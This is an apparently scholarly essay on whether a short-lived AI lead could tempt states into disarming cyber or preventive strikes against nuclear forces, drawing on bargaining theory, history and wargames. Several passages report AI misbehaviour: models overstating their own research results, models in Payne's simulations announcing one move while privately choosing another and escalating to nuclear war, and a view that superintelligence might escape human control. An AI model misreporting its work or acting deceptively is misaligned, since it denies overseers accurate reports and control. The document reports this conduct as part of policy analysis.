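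A plan that needs many exploits can become unusable within months, even if each exploit lasts for years on average. Suppose an attack on a command network requires 20 different exploits, each with an average life of 6.9 years, and that they fail independently at a constant rate. The attacker should expect to lose the first after about four months, and the chance that all 20 still work after a year is under 6 per cent. With one spare for each, the chance of still having a working exploit for all 20 purposes rises to 69 per cent, and with two spares to 95 per cent. But if exploits last only one year on average, that chance is below 1 per cent even with two spares for each. The leader therefore has to keep finding new flaws to keep its plan usable.

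The attacker also needs access to the target. *Expanding Tactical Cyber Operations for Information-Age Warfare* (Bass and Shives, 2026) explains that cyber tools for strategic targets must be tailored to a particular system, and that gaining and keeping access to that system takes far more resources than at lower levels of war. Once the victim has seen the tool, it can fairly easily repair the flaw the tool exploits. American leaders have seldom used such tools, partly because they are reluctant to use up a capability they may need later.

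A cyberweapon can remain useful for some time after its first use. As *Options for Persistence of Cyberweapons* explains, the victim must first detect the attack, then find the flaw, analyse the weapon, and write and install a patch. A disarming strike that lasts a few hours would be over before the victim could finish these steps. The danger to the attacker comes from rehearsing the strike, because testing an exploit on the real network would show whether it works but could also lead the defender to the flaw.

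Ablon and Bogart call some flaws "immortal" because they sit in products whose makers no longer issue updates, and a military network with decades-old parts may contain many of them. Programmers also remove flaws by accident when they rewrite code for unrelated reasons. A lagging state that modernises its command network could therefore remove the flaw that gives the leader access without learning that it existed.

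All of these figures predate AI models that can find and exploit flaws. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes an October 2026 experiment with GLM-5.3, a publicly downloadable model from the Chinese company Z.ai. The model wrote working exploits for six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each, using security fixes that the browser's developers had published but not yet delivered to users. The RAND researchers' sources had needed a median of 22 days to write a working exploit. A patch now helps attackers as soon as it becomes public. Military operators must test patches before installing them, so they may stay exposed for longer than most.

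AI probably makes individual exploits shorter-lived and easier to replace. Ablon and Bogart suggested that few flaws were discovered twice because groups looked for different things with different techniques. If the leader and the laggard search with similar AI models, they may find many of the same flaws a few months apart. A stockpile would then lose its value quickly, while the ability to produce new exploits would last about as long as the lead in AI. Smeets argues that the short life of cyberweapons benefits great powers, presumably because they have the resources to keep replacing them.

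### Conceal or reveal

A leader can make some advantages last longer by keeping them secret, but a capability cannot deter a rival that does not know about it. *Invisible Doomsday Machines* (Green and Long, 2017) illustrates the problem with the film *Dr. Strangelove*, in which the Soviet Union builds a machine that will automatically destroy all life if anyone attacks the country, but has not yet told the Americans. Unlike a new tank, which still works after the enemy learns about it, a method of disabling missiles through a software flaw may stop working because the enemy can repair the flaw. A rival will probably not believe a leader that merely announces it has such a method, but proving the claim may teach the rival how to respond.

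In the closest historical case, the United States developed an electronic warfare programme called CANOPY WING in the early 1980s to interfere with Soviet nuclear command and control, according to East German intelligence sources. Washington did not reveal the capability to Moscow because the Soviets seemed able to fix the weaknesses fairly easily. Green and Long think the Soviets may have fixed them for their strategic nuclear forces in the mid-1980s. If so, the advantage lasted only a few years. This account rests on one side's intelligence files. The United States never used the programme in a war, and nobody can say whether it would have worked.

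An advantage in finding submarines lasted longer. The United States tracked Soviet missile submarines very successfully in the 1960s and kept this secret for fear that Moscow would make the submarines quieter. After a spy ring told the Soviets, the United States lost the capability and took years to recover even part of it. Secrecy had delayed the Soviet countermeasure, but the United States could not control for how long.

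Green and Long propose that a state deciding whether to reveal a capability ask whether it could replace the capability if lost, and whether the adversary could respond quickly and cheaply. After a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner in 1983, the Reagan administration published intercepts of Soviet air defence radio traffic. The United States had other ways to listen, and the Soviet air defence forces were likely to resist an expensive overhaul. According to Green and Long's later article, *Conceal or Reveal?*, states are more likely to signal a secret capability in peacetime when they can replace it and the adversary cannot respond quickly and cheaply. The leader therefore has reason to conceal a flaw in the laggard's nuclear command network if it has no substitute and the laggard can repair the flaw in days.

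Deception can sometimes let a state reveal a capability without showing rivals how to counter it. In the 1980s the United States let the Soviet Union learn that stealth aircraft worked while feeding it false information about how. In 1988 the CIA had no evidence that the Soviets had a system to counter the aircraft. Mahnken adds in *Selective Disclosure* that a partial disclosure can push a rival into spending money on countermeasures against something it only half understands. CSIS's *Competition in the Shadow of Technology* gives three reasons a state may reveal a secret capability during a crisis: to avoid military action, to make brinkmanship less risky, or to compensate for weakness on the battlefield. A state in the lead could therefore use up a short-lived advantage by revealing it rather than attacking. But revealing a capability without losing it is harder with cyber flaws than with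 stealth, because a government that hears its command network is vulnerable knows where to look and can set AI to search for the flaw the same day.

Concealment also causes problems inside the leader's own government. Holmes (2020), in *Article Review 145*, warns that a weapon is likely to underperform, and could fail altogether, if its users never practise with it under realistic conditions. Few officials have clearance for all the secret programmes. One American wargamer called such capabilities "magic pixie dust" because players had to trust that they existed and would work, and a president deciding whether to rely on one would be in much the same position.

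AI may make secrets harder to keep. Pruet and colleagues distinguish social secrets, such as what a cabinet said about its war plans, from technological secrets, which are facts about the physical world or mathematics. Security measures protect social secrets, but anyone clever enough can discover a technological secret independently. Britain's signals intelligence agency invented public-key cryptography and kept it secret, but academic researchers published the same idea a few years later. A rival's AI could rediscover the leader's method without stealing anything, and the leader might never know. It could also be hard to tell when a lead had begun. American aircraft detected the first Soviet atomic test with paper filters that caught radioactive dust, but the Modern War Institute expects no equivalent for superintelligent AI.

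### The gap between American and Chinese models

Public measures of the AI lead mix the gap between American and Chinese companies with the gap between closed models, which their makers keep on their own computers, and open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. The two gaps overlap because the strongest open-weight models are Chinese.

Both gaps have shrunk since 2023. SemiAnalysis found that open models matched OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo in July 2024, about 16 months after its release, and GPT-4o that December, about seven months after its release. In April 2026 the US government's AI testing centre judged the newest model from the Chinese company DeepSeek to be about eight months behind, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). In July another Chinese company, Moonshot AI, unveiled Kimi K3, which placed above Opus 4.8, Anthropic's flagship model until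 June, in one popular ranking.

Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) estimates that on 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro was about three months behind the best closed models. Raschka measures the lag as the number of days between a closed model reaching a score and an open-weight model matching it. Epoch AI instead combines many tests into one index, and has a separate index for cyber capabilities. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) uses data from METR, an independent evaluation group, on the length of the tasks that models can complete, measured by how long they would take a skilled person. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on public tests with results on private tests, whose questions developers have not seen.

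| What the measure compares | Date | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's newest model with the leading American ones | April 2026 | about 8 months |
| Open and closed models, Epoch AI's general index | January to May 2026 | 4 months |
| Open and closed models, length of tasks | September 2026 | 4.4 months |
| Open and closed models, Epoch AI's cyber index | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro with the best closed models | December 2026 | 93 days |
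| Amazon's open-weight model Ergo with the best closed models | December 2026 | 177 days |
| Open and closed models, public tests | undated | 4 to 6 months |
| Open and closed models, private tests | undated | 8 to 10 months |

The difference between public and private test results suggests that some open models look better than they are, perhaps because their developers prepare them for well-known benchmarks. The lag in cyber capabilities matters most for the first premise, and it is longer than the general lag. Even a lag of a few months can mean a large difference in capability. Epoch AI compares the average 8-point gap on its general index to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Mozilla's figure of a 4.4-month lag means that closed models can complete tasks about 1.74 times as long as those open models can complete.

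Mozilla also estimates that the length of tasks models can complete doubles every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. If both rates continued, open models would catch up in about eleven months. This is a reason to doubt that the current gap will last, though few people would expect either trend to hold so steadily.

All of these comparisons use models that outsiders can test. OpenAI and Anthropic recently found weaknesses in internet cryptography using unreleased models, and a government with access to such models could be months further ahead than the published gap suggests. China's best model may also be unreleased. The table therefore shows fairly well how quickly knowledge spreads, but only roughly what either government could use immediately.

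The gap in computing power is separate from the gap in model quality. Interconnects describes Moonshot as competing with Anthropic and OpenAI with "far, far fewer resources", so a shortage of computers has not stopped a Chinese company from building a nearly equal model. It may still limit how many copies the country can run. If two states have the same model but one has ten times as many suitable chips, that state can search ten times as much code at once or run ten times as many research projects. Pruet and colleagues propose measuring "national inference compute", the rate at which a country can produce AI output of a given quality, and how long a government would need to take control of the country's computers in an emergency. A state with more chips could still fall behind a smaller rival in the first weeks of a crisis if hundreds of companies held those chips and the rival had already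 connected its computers to its armed forces.

### From a lead to a usable window

The usable window is the time between the leader fielding a capability and the laggard matching or countering it. Let *C* be the laggard's catch-up time, counted from the leader's breakthrough, and *F* the time the leader takes to field the capability. The window is then

*W* = *C* − *F*,

or nothing if *F* is longer than *C*. A leader with an eight-month lead that fields a software capability in one month has seven months in which to use it. If it needs four years to put up a constellation of satellites, and the laggard can counter them once its AI has caught up, the leader has no window at all.

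The table applies the formula to capabilities discussed earlier, using Pimpale's estimates of how long each side needs to build submarines and the drones that track them.

| What the leader builds | Fielding time | How the laggard responds | Catch-up time | Usable window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploits found by AI, with an eight-month lead | 1 month | Finds and repairs the flaws with equally good AI | 8 months | 7 months |
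| Exploits found by AI, with a three-month lead | 1 month | Finds and repairs the flaws with equally good AI | 3 months | 2 months |
| Satellites that track mobile launchers | 4 years | Covers the launchers' routes | A few months | None |
| Drones that track submarines | 2 to 4 years | Builds a new class of submarine | 5 to 7 years | 1 to 5 years |

The last row is the exception to the idea that hardware gives the leader no window of advantage. If the laggard cannot protect its submarines through tactics alone, it has to wait for new ones, and the leader's advantage could outlast its lead in AI by years. The third premise is therefore weakest in this case.

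Building time also matters if the laggard tries to match the leader's satellites instead of countering them. If it learns how to build them eight months after the leader and also needs four years to launch them, the leader would have the only constellation for eight months. Countering the satellites closes this window completely only because covering roads is faster than launching satellites.

A fielding time of one month is optimistic even for software. The AI may find a flaw in an afternoon, but getting the exploit into an air-gapped nuclear network could take years. A leading state that already had access to the network could move much faster. The length of the window therefore depends partly on espionage that began before the AI lead, and outsiders cannot measure that espionage.

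The leader would not know how long its own window would last either. The window is the time the laggard needs to catch up minus the time the leader needs to field the technology. If the laggard is three to ten months behind and fielding takes one to six months, the window could last as long as nine months or never open. A hidden countermeasure would make even the nine-month figure too high. The same subtraction applies to quantum decryption, where the catch-up time is how long the laggard takes to move to post-quantum cryptography.

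### Could a short lead become a permanent one?

Some writers reject the third premise because they expect AI to speed up AI research. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) calls this view the dominance doctrine. On this view, once AI can do most AI research, the country with the best models will improve them fastest, and its lead will grow until nobody can catch up. That country would then hold a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough military and economic superiority to dominate the rest of the world.

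Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known version of this argument in *Situational Awareness* (2024). If AI rapidly improves itself, a country only months ahead could have far superior systems while its rival's are still at roughly human level. He thinks the resulting military advantage would be decisive even against nuclear deterrents, because robot factories would make thousands of interceptors for every enemy missile. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), compare a state with sole possession of superintelligence to the conquistadors facing the Aztecs. Amadori and colleagues also describe two groups who disagree with this argument. One expects superintelligent AI to escape human control, which would leave no state in the lead. The other expects AI to automate much human work without enabling any country to overpower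 the rest.

Compounding progress makes a lead more valuable without necessarily making it longer. If two countries follow the same path three months apart, and capability doubles every six months, the leader is about 1.4 times as capable as its rival. If research accelerates until capability doubles every three months, the leader becomes twice as capable, but the rival still reaches each level three months later. The lead grows in months only if the rival takes longer than the leader did to get through the same stage. That could happen if the leader has more chips or better protects its work against copying and theft.

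METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published that November, is the best evidence that AI progress has begun to compound. Using Anthropic's internal data, METR estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. It attributed most of the speedup to AI helping with the research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative because publishing it could help other developers speed up too, so the company treats its research methods as an advantage it could lose.

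If Anthropic had doubled its speed and its rivals had not, their lag would grow. A rival that started three months behind would stay three months behind for the first three months, while it caught up with work Anthropic had done at the old pace. Its lag would then grow by half a month every month, so nine months after the speed-up it would be six months behind. Published lags show no such trend. Epoch AI's average was about three months in October 2025 and four in May 2026, and Raschka's figure for Kimi K3.1 Pro is again about three. The measures differ, and a recent acceleration would not yet be visible, but the rivals seem to have sped up too. An Anthropic pitch deck quoted by Amadori and colleagues predicted that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for anyone to catch up afterwards. As of December 2026, that has not happened with released models.

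AI is also much better at some parts of research than others. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI asked models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. After experiments costing thousands of dollars, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 per cent of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 per cent, and both overstated their results. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew of the method. The test covered only one invention, and models are improving quickly, but the result suggests that AI could not yet replace people in an important part of the research.

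The work that AI doesn't speed up limits how much faster research can go. If AI cut the time for half of all research work to zero, research would go only twice as fast. To make it ten times as fast, AI would have to do the same for nine-tenths of the work. Experiments that need scarce chips or laboratory time would then set the pace, and AI would have to speed those up too.

A short lead could still be decisive if capability jumps at some threshold. Pruet and colleagues contrast steady gains with abrupt ones and add a third possibility, "spiky" AI, which is extraordinary in a few areas such as cybersecurity. In their planning example, a military manoeuvre looks attractive for nine steps and turns out to be a trap on the tenth. An AI that plans twelve steps ahead can set the trap, and one that plans only eight will fall into it. The step from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra on the harder cyber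 range was a similar jump. A three-month lead matters a great deal if such a threshold falls within it and the leader is ready to exploit the advantage in that time.

Aschenbrenner's robot factories would shorten that preparation, but someone would have to build them first. Pimpale expects missile defences to take three to five years even with AI doing much of the engineering. The Modern War Institute cites the scholar Jeffrey Ding, who found that technologies with broad uses, such as electricity and the internet, took years or decades to spread. He also found that a state's ability to absorb them often mattered more than whether it had invented them. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary whom Pruet and colleagues interviewed, made the same point about armed forces, comparing one that cannot assimilate AI to someone at a feast whose jaw is wired shut. A country three months behind in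 models but a year quicker at putting them into service would field the resulting weapons nine months before its rival.

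## Why a temporary lead could cause a first strike

A state with a temporary lead may attack before it loses that advantage. The laggard may attack even earlier, to stop the lead from forming. In a crisis, either side may attack because it thinks the other is about to. The first two motives are preventive and the last is preemptive, and a fact that strengthens one can weaken another. For example, if everyone knows that a lead will last only six months, the leader has a reason to attack soon, while a laggard that expects to survive those six months may prefer to wait.

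Each motive has to outweigh the damage a war would do. Fearon, in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), starts from the fact that fighting destroys things both sides want, so some peaceful division of the disputed goods would always leave both better off than war would. A laggard certain to lose could give the leader most of what the leader wants. Fearon finds two reasons rational governments might still fight. They may have private information about their strength or resolve and a reason to lie about it. Or they may face a commitment problem, in which a bargain fails because one side cannot credibly promise to keep it once that side is stronger.

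A temporary lead creates a commitment problem because the lagging country can offer generous terms now, but nobody can force it to keep them once it catches up. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* notes that other countries can punish a state for breaking a treaty, but considers this only a slight restraint. The paper expects the problem to be especially severe with advanced AI because the first country to develop superintelligence might gain a decisive advantage.

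### The leader's reason to act before its lead lapses

Fearon's model of preventive war shows how large a shift in power has to be before it causes an attack. Two states divide a prize worth 1 in each period. The discount factor *d*, between 0 and 1, is the value they put today on receiving 1 in the next period, so owning the whole prize for ever is worth 1/(1 − *d*). The laggard would win a war with probability *q*₁ now and *q*₂ after catching up. War costs the leader *c*, and the winner keeps the prize for good. A leader that attacks now can expect

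(1 − *q*₁)/(1 − *d*) − *c*.

If it waits, the most the laggard can offer is the whole prize for one period. After catching up, the laggard will demand so much that the leader is only just willing to accept rather than fight. Waiting is therefore worth

1 + *d* × [(1 − *q*₂)/(1 − *d*) − *c*].

Attacking is better when

*dq*₂ − *q*₁ > *c*(1 − *d*)².

In this model, the leader attacks because it dislikes the peace it would otherwise have to accept, not because it fears that the laggard will attack later.

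As an invented example, let *q*₁ be 0.1, *q*₂ 0.5 and *d* 0.9, which makes the whole prize worth 10. The leader then attacks if war costs less than 8. The inequality gives a threshold of 35, which is too high because it implies that the laggard takes more than the whole prize. The inequality applies only while *q*₂ + *c*(1 − *d*) is no more than 1, which here means a cost of 5 or less. If war costs more than that, the laggard takes everything after catching up, so waiting is worth 1 to the leader and attacking is worth 9 − *c*.

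Suppose that nuclear retaliation would inflict a loss of 1,000 on the leader, a hundred times the value of the prize, and that the war would bring no other losses. A 0.5 per cent chance of retaliation, with an expected loss of 5, would not deter the leader, but a 1 per cent chance, with an expected loss of 10, would. A leader with a 99 per cent chance of sinking each of 12 submarines would still face an 11 per cent chance that at least one survived.

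This reassuring result depends on retaliation being far worse than losing the prize. If a government believes that losing the AI race means losing its country, retaliation may seem only twice as bad as defeat. If retaliation counts as a loss of 20 instead of 1,000, the leader would attack at any risk below 40 per cent. Describing AI as a race with one permanent winner can therefore make a first strike look more reasonable, even if the description is wrong.

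The model also assumes that the laggard takes everything it can after catching up. If the leader expects an equal split instead, waiting is worth 5.5, and it attacks only if its losses from war would be less than 3.5. If it expects to keep nine-tenths of the prize, it will not attack even if war would cause it no losses.

The speed of a shift in power matters as much as its size. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) shows that large, rapid shifts underlie preventive wars, preemptive attacks and disputes over things that make their owner stronger, such as strategic territory. Suppose the laggard's chance of winning rises from 0.1 to 0.5 in forty steps of 0.01 instead of all at once. At each step *dq*₂ − *q*₁ is negative, so the leader never attacks, however small the losses from fighting. The leader still loses the same amount of power in the end, but the laggard can compensate it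 along the way.

Powell adds another reason for war that does not depend on a shift in power. A state that must spend heavily forever to deter a rival may prefer to fight once and remove the threat. A leading state that expects an endless and expensive technological competition might see its lead as a rare chance to end the contest.

A first strike has to end the contest, and disabling a rival's command network for a few hours would not. The leading state might do better to extend its lead by sabotaging its rival's AI programme. Sabotage would be much less likely to provoke nuclear retaliation, and would probably tempt more governments than a disarming strike.

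### The laggard's reason to stop the lead from forming

Before the lead exists, the future leader is the state growing stronger, and the same model applies with the roles reversed. Suppose the two sides are evenly matched now, but the future laggard's chance of winning will fall to 0.1 in the next period. If the future laggard expects the lead to be permanent and the leader to take all it can, the future laggard attacks when war costs less than 4.

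If the lead lasts only one period and there is no war, the laggard at worst gives up the whole prize for that period and then returns to an equal share. The future leader can compensate it by conceding the whole prize beforehand. Waiting is then worth 5.05 to the laggard and attacking at most 5, so it waits even if starting a war would bring no losses. It has reason to attack only if it expects the leader to use the lead to start a war. In that case waiting is worth 1.9, and the laggard attacks if its losses from starting a war would be below 3.1. That threshold is somewhat higher if the leader's attack would do other damage too.

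| State deciding, with invented numbers | What it expects if it waits | It attacks if war costs less than |
|---|---|---|
| Leader | The laggard catches up in one step and takes all it can | 8 |
| Leader | The laggard catches up in one step and they split the prize equally | 3.5 |
| Leader | The laggard catches up in forty small steps | Never attacks |
| Future laggard | A permanent lead | 4 |
| Future laggard | A one-period lead that the leader uses only to bargain | Never attacks |
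| Future laggard | A one-period lead that the leader uses to attack | 3.1 |

The laggard's motive to strike first therefore depends mostly on the leader's intentions. The leader could remove most of that motive by convincing the laggard that it would not use a short lead to go to war, but this is hard to do while building the means to attack.

The laggard's military option is also worse, because it would be attacking a state whose nuclear forces are intact. Retaliation is close to certain and would do so much damage that a full-scale war makes no sense. Covert or limited attacks on the leader's AI laboratories, chip factories or power supply are more plausible, but even these may not appeal to the laggard. In a chapter of the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller of RAND suggests that China might prefer to let American companies do the expensive research first, steal the results and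 put them to better use. Sabotage would then slow the research that China hoped to copy.

### When each side fears the other will strike first

The third motive needs no long-term change in power. Let *f* be one side's chance of winning if it strikes first and *s* its chance if it strikes second, and let *a* and *b* be the two sides' costs of war, measured as shares of the prize. That side will keep the peace only if its peaceful share is at least *f* − *a*. The other side will keep the peace only if it does not have to give up more than *s* + *b*. No division satisfies both if

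*f* − *s* > *a* + *b*.

For example, let *f* be 0.9, *s* 0.3 and both costs 0.1. One side insists on at least 0.8 of the prize, but the other will concede at most 0.4. Both would still prefer many peaceful divisions to a war, but neither can trust the other not to attack. Powell treats this as another rapid shift in power. If a state holds back now, its rival may attack an hour later, reducing the state's chance of winning from 0.9 to 0.3.

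Since *f* − *s* can never exceed 1, the condition fails if either side would lose more in a war than the prize is worth. A technological lead held by one state does not meet the condition. The leader may be able to attack with few losses, but a laggard that attacked would still face the leader's nuclear weapons. The laggard would rather concede nearly everything, so the leader could get what it wanted without a war. Both sides would want to strike first whatever settlement was offered only if each could disarm the other.

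Fearon finds no sign that European leaders in 1914 thought no settlement could hold, even though they held extreme views about the advantage of striking first. They had lived at peace with the same military technology before July, and the advantage of moving first became a concern only late in the crisis. Fearon argues that first-strike advantages make war more likely by leaving fewer agreements that both sides would keep, so in 1914 relatively few mobilisations and other costly signals were enough to commit both sides to war.

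Fearon also distinguishes between a higher chance of winning and a wider range of outcomes. If a new technology makes both total victory and total defeat more likely, a state that cares mainly about survival may become more cautious. An untested attack on a nuclear command network is this kind of gamble.

Schelling's reciprocal fear of surprise attack, in which each side's suspicion feeds the other's, does not require such a large first-strike advantage. But Fearon notes Powell's later argument that rational adversaries would not enter this spiral. If neither side has any other reason to attack, each can work out that the other's fear has no basis. Schelling's model avoids this objection because it starts from some chance of an unprovoked attack. Intrusions into entangled systems could create that initial suspicion.

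A laggard that expects a disarming strike must weigh it against the retaliation its own first strike would bring. If the leader plans to disable the laggard's forces with few deaths, the laggard's population would suffer far more from a nuclear exchange than from the leader's attack. The leader might therefore be more tempted to launch a precise, non-nuclear attack, and the laggard might have less reason to preempt it. But the low death toll would do little to reassure the laggard's rulers if they expected the attack to remove them from power. In the 2025 volume, Fearon guesses that reciprocal fear during an intense crisis is more dangerous than a planned first strike, because few leaders would think a planned strike worth the risk.

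### The atomic monopoly, China's programme and Germany in 1914

The United States once had a temporary lead of this kind. From 1945 to August 1949 it was the only country with atomic bombs, and its officials knew that the monopoly would end. Some saw it as a wasting asset, to be used before it lost its value. Officials also overestimated how long it would last. In July 1949 the CIA thought the Soviet Union would most probably have a bomb by mid-1953, but the Soviets tested their first one the next month.

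NSC-68, a secret US policy paper from 1950, considered preventive war and rejected it. It argued that atomic attacks alone were unlikely to make the Soviet Union surrender, that Soviet forces could still overrun most of Europe and Asia, and that many Americans would find such a war repugnant. That September, the US Air Force suspended Orvil Anderson, the head of its Air War College, after he publicly offered to destroy the Soviet atomic sites. President Eisenhower raised the idea again in September 1953, when he asked his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, whether duty to future generations might require starting a war at the best moment. By early 1955, however, official policy ruled out preventive war.

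Fearon's inequality can explain this restraint, since a large shift in power does not cause war if the cost of war is high enough. The Soviet army could do that much damage to America's allies even without a bomb, which suggests that a laggard can deter a leader without secure nuclear retaliation. The moral objection is harder to fit into the model, unless one counts it as part of the cost of war.

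In 1963 and 1964 the United States had a much larger lead over China. President Kennedy asked the diplomat Averell Harriman to find out whether Moscow would act against the Chinese nuclear programme or accept American action, but the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was not interested. American officials studied sabotage and air strikes. State Department analysts argued that a small Chinese arsenal would change the balance too little to justify the risk. In September 1964 President Johnson and senior advisers decided to let China test a bomb rather than make an unprovoked attack at that time, and China tested one on 16 October.

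The outcome fits the theory, because American officials expected only a small shift in power. It also shows how uncertain a preventive attack can be. American intelligence expected a plutonium bomb, but China used enriched uranium, so an attack on the facilities that American officials considered most important might have missed the ones that produced the first weapon.

Germany in 1914 is the strongest of these cases for the theory. German leaders feared Russia's growing military power, including an army expansion due to be completed in 1917. Fearon argues that even if a stronger Russia had never attacked, it could have pursued a more aggressive policy in the Balkans and threatened the stability of Germany's ally Austria-Hungary. Russia could have promised restraint, but it had no way to guarantee that it would keep the promise once it was stronger. Still, German leaders seem to have hoped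 at first that Russia would accept Austria's action against Serbia. The fear of decline made them willing to risk a general war, but Fearon does not think it caused the war by itself.

The historian A. J. P. Taylor went further, claiming that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war. If he was right, the motive is common. But the American cases show that a state can have a large but shrinking lead and decide not to use it. Historians who study only wars will miss such decisions.

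### Wargames with people and with AI models

No government has had to decide whether to use a cyberattack to disarm a major nuclear power, so the closest evidence comes from games. Jacquelyn Schneider, Benjamin Schechter and Rachael Shaffer ran a series of them with 580 players for *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (2023). Teams played the leaders of a nuclear-armed state in a crisis with a nuclear-armed rival. Depending on the version of the game, a team had a cyber exploit against the rival's nuclear command system, a vulnerability in its own system, both or neither.

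Teams with an exploit were more inclined to wage aggressive campaigns against the rival's nuclear forces. Their confidence was a greater danger than fear of vulnerability, which did not lead players to use nuclear weapons preemptively. However, vulnerable teams were more likely to pre-delegate launch authority or automate their response, which raises the risk of accidental use.

These results are stronger evidence for the leader's motive to strike first than for the reciprocal fear of surprise attack. They also suggest that believing its exploit will work is enough to give the leader that motive. However, players in a game do not risk their families' lives, and a real president would probably ask harder questions about an untested exploit.

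Payne (2026) put AI models in a similar position in *AI Arms and Influence*. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played 21 simulated nuclear crises against one another and against copies of themselves. On each turn, both players assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, announced an intention and privately chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Sometimes the simulation replaced a player's choice with a more aggressive one, and the opponent could not tell that this was an accident.

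In a scenario called First Strike Fear, GPT-5.2 and Gemini both reached all-out nuclear war when they played each other. Gemini chose it deliberately by the fourth turn, while GPT-5.2 chose a final nuclear warning that the accident rule turned into a full attack. But in another game of this scenario, Claude recognised that both sides might be mistaking defensive preparations for a first strike, and de-escalated.

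Deadlines had a larger effect. Against the other models, GPT-5.2 lost all four games without a deadline and won six of eight with one. Payne scored actions on a scale where 450 meant the use of tactical nuclear weapons and 1,000 meant all-out nuclear war. The median of GPT-5.2's highest scores was 175 without a deadline and 900 with one. This is directly relevant to temporary leads, because a closing window is a kind of deadline. But the games with deadlines also used different scenarios, which may explain part of the change. The games also treated defeat at the deadline as final, which gave a losing player little reason to hold back.

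Payne found that in every game about a rising and a declining power, models reasoned that they should act before the balance shifted. This is weak evidence that they would notice such an opportunity on their own, because a player was told in the scenario that it might not come again. The models also made no concessions, however small, in 21 games, unlike most governments in real crises. All three models are now out of date. The simulations are more useful as a warning about relying on AI advice under time pressure than as a forecast of what human leaders would do.

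### Mistaken beliefs about who is ahead

An imagined lead can cause an attack. Mueller argues that decisions about war depend more on what leaders believe about advanced AI and expect from it than on how close anyone is to building it. A laggard that wrongly believes its rival is about to neutralise its nuclear forces has the same motive to strike first as one that is right. Mueller compares its position to Japan's in 1941, when Japanese leaders started a disastrous war because they thought peace would be worse.

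Leaders have little reliable information to base such beliefs on. Shanahan told Pruet and colleagues that decision-makers hear both that AI will end the human race and that it cannot add four-digit numbers. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) points out that nobody can count AI capabilities the way they count missiles, and that a state may enter a confrontation without knowing that an enemy has already compromised its systems. Both sides could therefore expect to win a confrontation.

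In 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain that they would defeat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put his country's chance of victory at 50 per cent if it attacked at once. Japan had better intelligence and knew how much its army had improved. According to Fearon, Japan could not use this knowledge to bargain, because the Russians would not have believed its claims without proof, and revealing its war plan would have ruined the plan. A state with secret access to a rival's command network would face the same difficulty.

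The laggard's refusal to give way would not necessarily correct the leader's mistake either. Fearon knew of no clear case in which a government concluded from an opponent's stubbornness that the opponent was stronger than it had thought. Governments usually conclude only that the opponent is more determined. An overconfident leader might therefore keep trusting an untested exploit throughout a crisis.

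Two chapters in the 2025 volume disagree about whether ambiguity or speed is the greater danger. The political scientist Sarah Kreps argues that it is ambiguity, because states that cannot see each other's capabilities or intentions assume the worst, as the United States and the Soviet Union often did between 1945 and 1962. In her view, the most dangerous situation would be a long period in which everyone expects transformative AI but nobody knows who has it. She would therefore prefer faster development, provided that rivals can see enough of each other's computing power and test results to follow each other's progress. Advanced AI could then help by simulating how each side would interpret the other's actions.

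Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI researcher, attributes the risk of a first strike to speed. Competition already leads companies to test their models less thoroughly, and automated forces might escalate a conflict before people understood it. The Cold War became more stable only after years of work on deterrence theory, diplomacy and military contacts, whereas AI can change the situation within weeks or months. A state that thinks a rival will soon be able to neutralise its nuclear deterrent may feel it has to strike immediately, even with incomplete information.

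Kreps and Brundage disagree partly because they expected AI to advance at different speeds. Kreps expected artificial general intelligence in 15 to 30 years, while Brundage expected AI to do almost every valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people by the end of 2027. Progress since they wrote in 2025 has been closer to Brundage's timetable, which leaves less time for the arrangements they both want.

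Kreps's remedy works against mistaken beliefs but may not work against a real shift in power. In Fearon's account of preventive war, both sides know exactly who is stronger and how this will change. Clear evidence that a decisive lead was about to form or disappear could strengthen the motive to attack. Powell finds a similar pattern before the Second World War. Britain was very uncertain about Hitler's aims in the 1930s, and as that uncertainty fell, it became more confident that he was an opponent it would rather fight than satisfy. Transparency is therefore most reassuring when it shows that the lead is small or slow to form.

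### Threatening sabotage to prevent a bid for dominance

*Superintelligence Strategy*, by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, proposes using the laggard's motive to keep the peace. Under "mutual assured AI malfunction", a state that tries to gain sole control of superintelligence can expect its rivals to sabotage the project. The threatened measures escalate from spying and covert sabotage to open cyberattacks and then missile strikes on data centres. If every major power expects this, none should think a bid for dominance worth attempting. The paper says the great powers are already in roughly this position, and suggests building data centres far from cities so that an attack on one would kill fewer people.

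The threat works differently from mutual assured destruction, which its name recalls. Nuclear retaliation follows an unmistakable attack and would destroy the attacker. Sabotage has to happen before the lead becomes decisive, so rivals must judge when to act from incomplete evidence, and it may only delay the leading state's project. That state might accept the risk of sabotage, since success would be worth far more than the project cost. The threat may also not cover software advances, which a government can make in ordinary data centres without building anything new for rivals to see.

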